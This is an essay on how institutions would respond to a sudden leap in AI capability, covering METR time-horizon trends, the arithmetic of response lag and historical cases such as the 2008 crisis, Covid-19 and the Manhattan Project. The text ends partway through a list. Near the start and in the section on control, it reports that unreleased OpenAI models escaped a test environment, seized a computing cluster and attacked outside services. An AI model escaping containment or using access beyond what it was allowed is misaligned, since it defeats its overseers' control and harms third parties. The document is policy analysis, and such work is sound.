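# How governments, security agencies and investors would respond to a sudden leap in AI capability

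## What a sudden leap is and who would respond to it

A sudden leap in AI is a gain in capability large enough to matter to national security or the economy that arrives faster than institutions normally act. The companies most likely to produce one are the frontier labs, which train the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Most of the institutions that would have to respond act more slowly than the technology develops, but some are faster than others. The same gain can be manageable for a central bank, which can lend overnight, and sudden for a legislature, which may need a year or two to pass a law.

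By late 2026, a sudden leap in AI capability is a practical problem. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. During the year, AI systems also made discoveries about encryption, a field central to security agencies' work. In July, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. That same month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes both events in a plan for federal policy and adds that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all of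 AI research by 2028. Some outsiders now expect it sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that in 2027 a lab will probably have AI researchers good enough to replace its human ones, unless someone deliberately slows the work down.

### Releases, acceleration and hidden capabilities

The simplest kind of leap occurs when a lab releases or announces a model much stronger than the last one. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a leap of this kind, with a marked jump in cybersecurity skill. Everyone learns of such a model on the same day, which helps, but no one learns everything it can do that day. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the European think tank CFG, explains that a test can show that a model has a capability, but no number of tests can show that it lacks one. A model that never lies in a hundred trials, for example,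 might still lie in another. CFG's examples of abilities that users found after release are mostly harmless oddities from the first months of ChatGPT, but the same reasoning applies to stronger models, whose undiscovered abilities could be more harmful.

Acceleration is harder to see because the leap is in the pace of progress. AI does more of the AI research, and each new model comes sooner after the last. The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined internal data on training and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

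A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast the researchers themselves are working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through the steps:

- Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for the whole to go twice as fast.
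- Algorithmic progress itself needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, progress varies with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 requires 4 to 9 times the labour.
- Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, which pushes the requirement up again, to perhaps 10 times.

The last figure is rough and assumes equal weighting, but it is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come soon and as weaker evidence that runaway progress will follow. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power refutes the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still slow progress later.

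A lab can have a capability before outsiders know of it, and this can also hide an acceleration in progress. Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that Mythos was a single step up in an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that one could argue for that view from public models alone. Outside measurement can miss such an acceleration. IFP reports that the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up in its own benchmarking as of August 2026. Even when an outside group gets access, others may not see its evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors, and METR conceded that much of that evidence had more than one plausible reading. Officials who have only the public version can therefore read METR's conclusion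 but only a minority of the reasons for it.

### Who responds

Heads of government want to keep their country safe and ahead of its rivals, and to avoid angering the public. They can issue orders, direct agencies and call in company executives. Security agencies want to use a new capability early and keep it from adversaries. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, can spy on foreign labs and harden networks. It can also help domestic labs guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Financial authorities (finance ministries, central banks and bank supervisors) want payments and credit to keep working, and they can lend in an emergency or order banks to repair weak systems.

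Legislatures want answers for their voters and a say in the outcome. They control the budget, write statutes and can compel testimony. Mowshowitz has urged Congress to compel testimony from Anthropic to get the full METR findings. Courts want to resolve disputes under existing law, and they can stop a government or a company, but only after somebody sues. Investors want returns, and they supply or withhold the money that pays for training. Rival states don't want to fall behind, and they can race, steal the weights, bargain or attempt sabotage.

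Several of these actors can reach a frontier lab at once, and in the United States it is not clear which one leads. IFP wants the White House to make the Department of Commerce the lead. The department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's office for testing AI models. IFP also wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior official. Experts still have to ask for a clear division of labour in the second half of 2026, which suggests that much of any response would go into working out who is responsible.

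### Noticing, deciding, acting

An institution has to notice the leap, decide what to do and then carry it out. Response lag is the time from when a capability first exists to when the institution's response takes effect, so it includes any months in which no outsider knows about the capability.

Noticing a leap takes time even when the model is public. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a single evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks and that it skips some releases. For models in internal use, officials depend largely on what companies choose to tell them. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-out. Two bills before Congress would change this. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the AI Incident Reporting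 Act would cover internal models that can materially speed up AI research.

Sometimes a leap becomes known through an event rather than a report. A warning shot is an alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger is real, as the July attacks did. It shortens the lag only if decision-makers hear of it and agree on what it showed, and agreeing is probably harder.

Deciding is quick when someone has settled the answer in advance. The US government and the labs have no agreed guidelines for a capability explosion driven by automated research, so IFP proposes that CAISI write some, including "if-then" commitments in which reaching a given level of capability triggers a given measure. After a decision, it takes more time to hire inspectors, patch systems or move computing power from one use to another, and the response isn't complete until that work is done.

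### The arithmetic of response lag

Suppose that a measured ability doubles every *d* months and that a response takes *L* months. When the response takes effect, the ability has grown by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*).

The most widely used measure for *d* is the length of the tasks that AI can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. An agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that horizons had doubled every 196 days over the long run and every 131 days since 2023. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, according to Faisal, who cites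 The Information.

The illustrative lags below are two months for a hurried executive measure, six for a new agency programme, and eighteen for a statute and the rules under it.

| Doubling time | 2-month lag | 6-month lag | 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (long-run trend) | 1.2× | 1.8× | 5.9× |
| 4.3 months (since 2023, as of January 2026) | 1.4× | 2.6× | 18× |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1.5× | 3.2× | 32× |

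If the best model today can do a 40-hour task, then at the current rate of progress the best model would handle tasks of about 59 hours when the two-month measure takes effect, a little over three weeks of full-time work at six months, and about 1,280 hours, or eight months of full-time work, at eighteen months. A statute that takes eighteen months to come into force would therefore be written for the 40-hour model but apply to the 1,280-hour one.

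The choice of doubling time, *d*, matters most for the slowest institutions. IFP's plan still uses the seven-month figure. A legislator who relied on it would prepare for a sixfold increase in capability over eighteen months, but would face a 32-fold increase if the newer trend held. The delays in noticing and acting add together, so shortening either by a month has the same effect, avoiding about 21% growth in capability at the current rate. Shortening the delay in noticing may well be cheaper, since a reporting rule costs less than an inspectorate. If a leap stays secret for two months before a six-month response, capability grows by a factor of 4.7 instead of 3.2.

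All this assumes that the doubling time *d* stays constant, but an acceleration in AI research would shorten it. If *d* fell to 1.8 months halfway through an eighteen-month response, there would be two and a half doublings in the first nine months and five in the next nine, making the factor about 180.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such a shift cancels out of the lag calculation because it affects the starting and ending horizons equally, but a 10% error in the doubling time would change the factor of 32 to as little as 23 or as much as 47.

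### What task length leaves out

The larger doubts concern what a time horizon measures, and METR itself lists the limits. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Unlike most jobs, they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. A 50% chance of success is far below what most employers, or most attackers with only one chance, would accept.

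Equal multiples of task length can also differ in how much difficulty they add. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A factor of 32 describes the length of tasks and does not mean that an AI is 32 times as able.

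Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that the measure is misleading about real work. He compared extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal reports those internal horizons as about 16 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. METR's November update also reports poor results on tasks that need judgment. When models designed AI evaluations for METR's own use, staff found none good enough. However, Naam's comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration.

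For a government, the objection matters more in some fields than in others. Breaking into a computer has a checkable result, and METR's suite includes cybersecurity, so the fast doubling time is a fair guide to the danger that a security agency worries about first, though not to how soon AI will replace managers. The formula also doesn't measure harm. Defenders get the stronger models too, and whether they end up better or worse off depends on whether they or the attackers use them first.

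### Control, and four questions for every case

Whether a fast response is a good one depends on how it affects two kinds of control over the system. Technical controllability is a developer's ability to correct, limit or stop its own AI system. Institutional controllability is a state's ability to make developers limit or stop a system, or to do so itself. In July, OpenAI's monitoring and restraints failed to hold its own models, which was a technical failure. There was no legal duty to tell the public about it, which was an institutional gap. A response can also strengthen one kind of control while weakening the other. For example, a government that took a lab's models into a secret facility would have more power to halt them, but might lose the outside researchers who would have found their faults.

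Four questions make it possible to compare cases as far apart as a banking panic, a bomb project and the release of an AI model:

1. When did the institution know, measured from the moment the capability or danger existed?
2. Who decided, and what did they want?
3. Which instrument did they use: money, an order, a law, a contract, secrecy, force?
4. Did control over the system increase, and in which of the two senses?

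## The 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 as evidence of competence

Whether a government would handle a sudden leap well depends partly on its competence, which nobody can measure in advance. The usual substitute is history: find past events that resemble the arrival of very capable AI and look at how officials coped. An early attempt is MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013). Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to compare several events with the future invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most mental work. They settled on six features of AGI that a past event should largely share if it is to be informative:

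1. The threat arrives at a time that is hard to predict.
2. The world has very little experience with it.
3. A good outcome may require difficult coordination between countries.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

The fifth feature matters a great deal for judging competence, because officials who ignore a danger that will mostly hurt other people may be callous rather than incompetent. Their record is a poor guide to how they would respond to a danger to themselves.

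| Past event | How it compares with AGI | Verdict in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Harm falls mainly on poor people in poor countries and is far smaller than the possible harm from AI | Limited insight |
| 2008 financial crisis | Hurt a broad range of people, many powerful ones among them; prevention needed many parties to coordinate | A small reason for concern |
| Geomagnetic storms, which can damage satellites and power grids | Expected losses of $30 million to $30 billion a year | Far too small to compare |
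| Eradication of smallpox | Needed global coordination, but against a disease known for millennia | Only somewhat analogous |
| CFCs, the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer | A global risk that governments may have dealt with surprisingly swiftly | Needs more study |
| Cuban missile crisis | Leaders' own lives were at stake, and they made many poor decisions | Tentative evidence against competence; needs more study |

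CFCs are the most encouraging case, but Sinick had summarised only the first 100 pages of one book about them, and people still dispute whether governments acted quickly enough.

The Cuban missile crisis is harder to interpret. Ruhl's *Sixty years after the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022) recounts how close the United States and the Soviet Union came to nuclear war from 16 to 29 October 1962. Sinick argued that even if the chance of all-out war was only 1%, the leaders' willingness to run that risk with their own lives at stake is evidence against elites handling AI well. MIRI labelled this a guess. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* presents the leaders more favourably, arguing that an AI trained on the doctrine of the day and trusted with the decision might have launched an attack. Both readings can be right, since the leaders blundered into the crisis and then found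 a way out. Mikko suggests in *Mikko's Shortform*, a forum post, that a sudden AI breakthrough could start a similar standoff. It would probably be harder to end, because inspectors can watch missiles leave an island but can't easily confirm that a lab has stopped its work.

### Why 2008 counted against policymakers

Sinick based his account of the financial crisis on one book, *After the Music Stopped* by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Blinder blames a housing bubble, heavy borrowing, lax regulators, disgraceful mortgage lending, opaque securities built on those mortgages, rating agencies that vouched for them, and pay schemes that rewarded gambling. The crisis is only partly comparable to AGI. Financial crises recur, so this one differed from earlier ones more in degree than in kind. Preventing it would have required national rather than global coordination.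 Few lives were at stake, and some of the key figures collected large bonuses.

The crisis still counted as mild evidence against competence. A recession is bad for most businesses and workers, and many people in power lost out too, yet they failed to recognise the problem and prevent it. Sinick thought the reasons for the failure could also apply to AI. Several officials neglected tail risk, the small chance of a very bad outcome. Lawrence Summers, for example, ignored Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing. Born ran the US regulator for derivatives in the late 1990s. Charles Ferguson, in an essay on interest.co.nz, argues that Summers was no exception among economists and doubts, on similar grounds, that policymakers understand AI.

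Some of the risks also fell outside every agency's remit, so each official could assume that someone else would handle them. Sinick noted that people would presumably stop waiting for others if they thought AI was likely to kill them, so this habit does the most damage while the risk still looks small. The United States has a similar gap in 2026, since it is still unclear which part of the government leads on AI.

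Officials did much better at responding to the crash than at preventing it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, counts the 2008 response as a success. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to lend, guarantee and bail out in order to stop a collapse of credit. They understood how panic spreads between banks well enough to agree quickly on a diagnosis. Permanent controls followed, including one under which a bank that scores above set thresholds for its importance to the financial system automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. IFP now wants roughly this kind of "if-then" commitment for AI.

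New law took much longer than emergency lending. According to the essay *We Must Prepare For an AI Bubble Now*, officials had few ready-made ideas for repairing the system and lost months before Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. The act became law in July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. At the current doubling time, the length of the tasks AI can do would grow about 70-fold in 22 months. Congress loosened some of the act's rules in 2018.

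Institutional control over banks therefore did increase, but the increase came late and was not entirely permanent. Sinick counts the crisis against policymakers because they failed to prevent it, while Wilkinson and colleagues count it in their favour because of what policymakers built afterwards. For AI, the question of prevention matters more to anyone who thinks the first serious failure might be impossible to repair.

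### Whether elites act on what they can see

Muehlhauser had put the general question to readers a few months before the study came out. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, gave several reasons for concern: elites had mishandled the financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War, and AI might arrive suddenly. He also set out an argument for hope, whose basic structure he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman:

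- Visible signals will probably precede AI of human level, because performance in most fields improves smoothly and researchers keep measuring it.
- Elites who see such signals will probably take safety measures, as they did about asteroids, and selfishness favours action on AI more than it does on climate change.
- If they take measures, things will go well, because leaders can find the best experts by simple means (looking for Nobel prizes, for instance) and early AI systems can help to make later ones safe.

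Muehlhauser wasn't reassured, because he put the chance of no visible signals at more than 10%, thought that elites often fail to act even with plenty of warning, and expected their measures to fall short. In a June follow-up, *Elites and AI* (2013), he answered the title question "probably not".

Readers disputed the point about selfishness. One objected under Muehlhauser's post that a lab or country which holds back bears the whole burden itself, while the harm from recklessness falls on everyone, as with climate change. Another asked whether AI was more like CFCs, which governments could ban cheaply, or like carbon dioxide, where the remedy is well known but too expensive to be popular. AI now looks closer to carbon dioxide, given how much money is at stake. A more optimistic reader pointed out that states had built more than 10,000 nuclear weapons and used only two. That is a real achievement,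 but it is a single case and could owe a good deal to luck.

After thirteen years, the premise about visible signals has held up best. Given METR's curves, the lab employees' appeal and OpenAI's July break-out, nobody in government can plausibly claim there was no warning. The argument for hope now depends mainly on whether elites act on warnings, and Covid-19 is the best recent test of that.

### Covid-19, January to April 2020

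Doctors in Wuhan noticed unusual clusters of pneumonia in late December 2019, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an expert group that reviewed the response for WHO, judged even this too slow. Its summary report, *COVID-19* (2021), found that too many countries then chose to "wait and see" for a month. Several countries that took steps immediately after the declaration had low death tolls, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021), which covered a discussion of the panel's findings. All the countries had the same public warning, so ignorance can't explain the whole difference between them.

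Britain is the best-documented example of waiting. Its official inquiry, under the retired judge Heather Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month". The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* says that Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired no meetings of the government's emergency committee that month, and that the Cabinet did not meet during the school half-term break. According to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, the inquiry concluded that voluntary measures before 16 March might have made a lockdown unnecessary. Johnson ordered a lockdown on 23 March, seven and a half weeks after the WHO's declaration.

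The inquiry put a number on the last week of that delay. In RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025), Hallett is quoted as saying that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%. The formula for response lag gives a sense of what this implies. If deaths rise in proportion to the number of people infected when restrictions begin, a week's delay multiplied them by 1/0.52, or about 1.9, and the doubling time was

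7 / log₂(1.92) ≈ 7.4 days.

The 48% comes from a model of something that never happened, and it assumes people would have obeyed a week earlier, when fewer of them were frightened. Even so, a factor of 1.9 for a single week shows how much harm a delay can do when the danger is growing exponentially. At the current rate, the length of tasks that AI can handle grows by the same factor in about 3.4 months.

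Investors also reacted late, though sooner than ministers. The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, kept rising until 19 February, almost three weeks after WHO's declaration, and then fell by about a third in less than five weeks. Investors had money at stake and strong reasons to think ahead, but they too had given little weight to a public warning. Their selling was in the news before most Western governments imposed serious restrictions.

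After that, some institutions moved very fast. The Federal Reserve made an emergency cut in interest rates on 3 March, cut them close to zero on 15 March, and on 23 March promised to buy as much government debt as markets needed. It wanted to keep credit flowing, as in 2008, and it needed no new law to start buying. Vaccines took longer, but they were developed faster than any before them. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January, Moderna began a human trial in March, and British regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. Scientists had worked on the underlying technology for years, and the US government paid manufacturers to produce doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

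In these successes, as in the bank rescues of 2008, the instrument or much of the research already existed, and somebody had the authority and money to use it. Masks and test kits, by contrast, were cheap and familiar, but few governments had stockpiled enough, so there was little to use when the decision came. International control hardly improved. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the global response as improvised and note that the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's member states later adopted, either omits commitments on vaccines and financing or leaves them non-binding.

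### From Covid to AI

While the pandemic was still spreading, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2020) drew on it in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* to respond to the hope that AI would arrive gradually enough for society to adjust. She counted a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. People who find a slow takeoff reassuring expect institutions to learn from earlier, weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the problem is serious.

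Krakovna argued that Covid had offered all of these advantages and that most institutions wasted them. They had experience of SARS, a related virus, but did not adapt its lessons to a disease that people could pass on without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month to buy protective equipment and build up testing while the virus spread in China, and most did neither. Commentators were still comparing Covid to flu in March. Anyone who acted in time had to do so before there was a consensus, and so risked looking hysterical. She concluded that unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one.

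The most detailed reply in the discussion of Krakovna's post made three objections. Covid posed many new problems, whereas the causes of misbehaviour in AI systems should stay much the same as the systems get stronger. Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if institutions have years to decide. Developers can also learn from failures in weak systems to prevent failures in strong ones, while health officials could only limit the harm from a virus that already existed.

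Another reader answered the objection about new problems by pointing out that governments had failed at old, well-understood problems too, and the critic agreed. The objection about prevention is better, but it moves the comparison to the years before 2020, when governments also did poorly. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found that governments had not acted on years of warnings that a pandemic was coming.

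The point about timing is the most interesting because the expected timeline has changed since 2020. The critic was counting on several years for the important decisions, but there may be only one if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027. A two-month lag, like the one over Covid, still looks tolerable. But the critic also conceded that AI might never produce the kind of obvious emergency that made governments act that quickly. Without one, the relevant lag is the year or two that ordinary legislation takes.

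Krakovna partly accepted another objection, that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff than a slow one. She suggested that the response during 2020 is evidence about how institutions would handle a takeoff lasting months, and that preparation before 2020 is evidence about one lasting years. Covid is evidence against institutional competence on both timescales, but the evidence is clearer on the longer one, where institutions could not blame surprise.

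There was also some evidence of learning, as a later commenter on Krakovna's post judged that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. But the improvement was mixed. Britain delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas, and several countries banned travel over Omicron when it was already spreading at home. Institutions may well get better at responding to a danger that closely resembles the last one, but each sudden leap in AI is likely to be a less familiar problem.

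### Do warning shots produce good policy?

Many people who expect governments to be slow about AI hope that a warning shot will prompt them to act. Nate Soares, who later ran the same institute as Muehlhauser, thought Covid had refuted this hope. In early 2021, according to *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022), he advised colleagues to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. He proposed a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. By his account, the campaign achieved "approximately nothing", although conditions were about as favourable as they could be. Millions had just died, a laboratory accident was a possible cause, and only a handful of researchers with little money behind them wanted the work to continue. AI has an enormous industry behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe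 is more abstract. He argued that if governments could not manage the easier problem of pandemic policy after a real disaster, they would not manage AI after a near miss.

Soares anticipated the reply that sensible advisers were still too junior in 2021 and would have more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy with it, but asked why anyone should expect them to have so much more influence by then. The question matters somewhat less now, because few people still expect to have that long.

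His main piece of evidence has weakened a little. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and a suspension of other federally funded work of that kind until new rules were ready. This is much less than a global ban, but it suggests that a warning shot can eventually change policy once a government with its own reasons to act comes to power, though a five-year delay would be far too long for AI.

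Replies to Soares gave counterexamples. Governments acted forcefully after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They spent heavily to fix the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, before it could do serious harm. The United States paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed, and it tracks asteroids. The reader who listed these suggested that it helps if the decision-makers are themselves threatened, if the harm has a definite date, and if a remedy is ready to use. Another reader had worked on pandemic policy in Britain and found it surprisingly easy to have an influence.

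Not all of the examples help the case for warning shots. Y2K didn't need one, because everyone knew the deadline in advance. The response to 11 September shows that strong action after a shock can still be bad policy. It was fast and forceful, but it led to the Iraq War, which Muehlhauser had listed among the failures of elites. A defender of Soares added that AI is harder than any problem governments have solved, so showing that they sometimes do well isn't enough; they would have to do better than ever before. That seems right if governments must solve the whole problem, but too demanding if they only need to gain time, for example by making companies report incidents or delay a release.

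Labs might also respond where governments don't. In 2022 one commenter cited a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The lab employees' appeal for pacing came in the same month as OpenAI's break-out. It is unclear whether the break-out influenced any of them, but 7% now looks too low.

People on both sides of this debate agree that most of the work has to happen before the event. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* attributes its author's immediate reaction to ChatGPT to years spent thinking about what such a system would mean, and argues that earlier warnings had little effect because even the experts disagreed about what they were seeing. *Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful that useful warnings will come, but complains that almost nobody is working on how to respond to them.

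Wilkinson and colleagues build a strategy on this idea. They think binding international rules on AI are close to impossible at present, because the United States and China each put national advantage first and companies far outspend their regulators. A crisis could briefly change this by making inaction worse than agreement. They don't wish for a crisis, and they warn that the governance it produces may not be good. They recommend drafting treaties now, agreeing on "red lines" that would trigger action, giving government AI institutes a formal role in emergencies, and setting up private channels between rivals. The precedents are encouraging. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban crisis. American officials drafted an amendment extending the ozone treaty to a newer group of chemicals years before other countries were ready to adopt it in 2016.

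The paper's closest parallel to AI is WannaCry, a piece of malicious software. In May 2017 it locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations, including Britain's National Health Service, had not installed it. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a web address. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority or a plan.

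Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is undeniable, it hurts all the major powers about equally, and it falls in a field where people trust the experts and institutions already exist to coordinate a response. OpenAI's break-out fits this description poorly. It damaged a few companies, and other governments could treat it as one American firm's problem. It resembles WannaCry more than the 2008 crisis, so on this theory the most likely result is better security at home and very little change abroad.

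### What a handful of cases can show

All of these comparisons rest on few events. MIRI published its findings early to get criticism, and said that it could not yet draw confident conclusions about how policymakers would handle AGI. Wilkinson and colleagues studied three crises and judged that the response worked in two of them, at least domestically. If those three were a random sample of crises, someone who started with no opinion about how often governments respond well could say with 90% confidence only that the true rate is between 25% and 90%. The paper also names four conditions for success, but three cases are too few to show which of them made the difference.

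The sample isn't random, either. Wilkinson and colleagues picked their crises to show three different styles of response, and Soares picked the policy he had been following. Starting from famous crises also leads analysts to overcount failures of prevention, because dangers that officials remove in time seldom become famous. Y2K is a rare exception, though many people remember it as a false alarm. Studying treaties and institutions can create the opposite bias, because the ones that still exist are the easiest to find.

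A better method would choose the cases and define success before looking at the outcomes, and would include near misses and little-noticed successes. MIRI's six criteria were a start, but it applied them to whichever cases Sinick had time to read about. Its list for later work, written seven years before Covid, included pandemics, nuclear proliferation, recombinant DNA and near-Earth objects. Sinick did not examine the invention of the atomic bomb, which meets most of the six criteria.

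## The Manhattan Project and the prediction of a state-run AI project

The US government took almost two and a half years to decide to build an atomic bomb. It then built one in three and a half years, with about 130,000 people and nearly $2 billion. People who expect the state to take control of AI often have this precedent in mind, in which the government started slowly but then took almost complete control of the technology within the United States.

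### A slow start, then a crash programme

Scientists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission, and physicists elsewhere heard within weeks. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein write a warning to President Franklin Roosevelt. *Einstein's Letter*, part of the US Department of Energy's online history, recounts that Roosevelt took over two months to meet the economist Alexander Sachs, who brought him the letter. Roosevelt was noncommittal when they met on 11 October, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning, and by 19 October Roosevelt had set up a committee to study uranium.

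The committee did little, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. Vannevar Bush, who ran military research from 1940, kept the work small because he and his colleagues feared that it would produce power but not a weapon, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Scientists in Britain changed Bush's mind. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, calculated in March 1940 that a bomb might need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. The British government set up a group codenamed the MAUD Committee to check. Its draft report reached Bush in July 1941 and estimated that ten kilograms would be enough, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. The Energy Department's *The MAUD Report* attributes the report's influence to its definite plan, drawn up by scientists whom Washington trusted.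 James Conant, Bush's deputy, had wanted to shelve uranium research until after the war, but the museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him as saying in September 1941 that if anyone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first".

On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt told Bush to speed up the research but not to start production without permission. An American review then estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million. Bush forwarded it to Roosevelt on 27 November, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, and Roosevelt returned the papers on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten "OK". By the spring, according to the department's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, the scientists finally had plenty of money, but they now had deadlines and too little time.

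The Army took over that summer and put General Leslie Groves in charge in September. According to the National Constitution Center, the government seized land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for a production plant and its workers. More than 90% of the money went on factories and bomb material, and this spending was at least eighteen times the 1941 estimate. Part of the overrun was deliberate, because Groves paid for several methods of making the material at once in case some failed.

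| Event | Date | Months since Einstein's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt sets up the uranium committee | October 1939 | 2 |
| British report reaches Bush | July 1941 | 23 |
| Roosevelt approves building a bomb | January 1942 | 29 |
| First test, in New Mexico | July 1945 | 71 |
| Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act | August 1946 | 84 |
| First Soviet test | August 1949 | 120 |

If a government took 29 months to decide what to do about AI, the length of the tasks that AI can do would grow more than 250-fold at the current rate. The delay mattered less in 1939 because only a state could pay for an atomic bomb, and no American company was building one while the US government hesitated.

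### What secrecy achieved

Army security officers kept the project secret from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union, which was then an ally. The Soviet government heard about British and American plans in September 1941, almost a year before the Army took over, probably from a spy in the British civil service. The secrecy was also a clue for Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, who noticed that British and American work on fission had stopped appearing in journals and wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942.

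At least three people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, were passing secrets to Moscow, and none of them knew about the others. Most of the atomic spies were volunteers who believed in communism, so they were hard to catch by watching for bribes. The Energy Department's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* estimates that the spies brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The device the Soviets tested in 1949 had virtually the same design as the one the Americans tested in 1945.

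### A monopoly at home and no agreement abroad

In October 1945 President Harry Truman asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill quickly. The Army had helped write it, and Groves, Bush and Conant testified that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic power, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Many of the project's scientists objected. Congress rejected the bill because it gave the military too much power, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and Truman stopped supporting it too. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute in December. Truman signed a version of it on 1 August 1946, almost a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, and civilians took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

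The Atomic Energy Act went further than most nationalisations:

- A commission of five civilians became the only lawful owner of any plant that could make enough material for a bomb.
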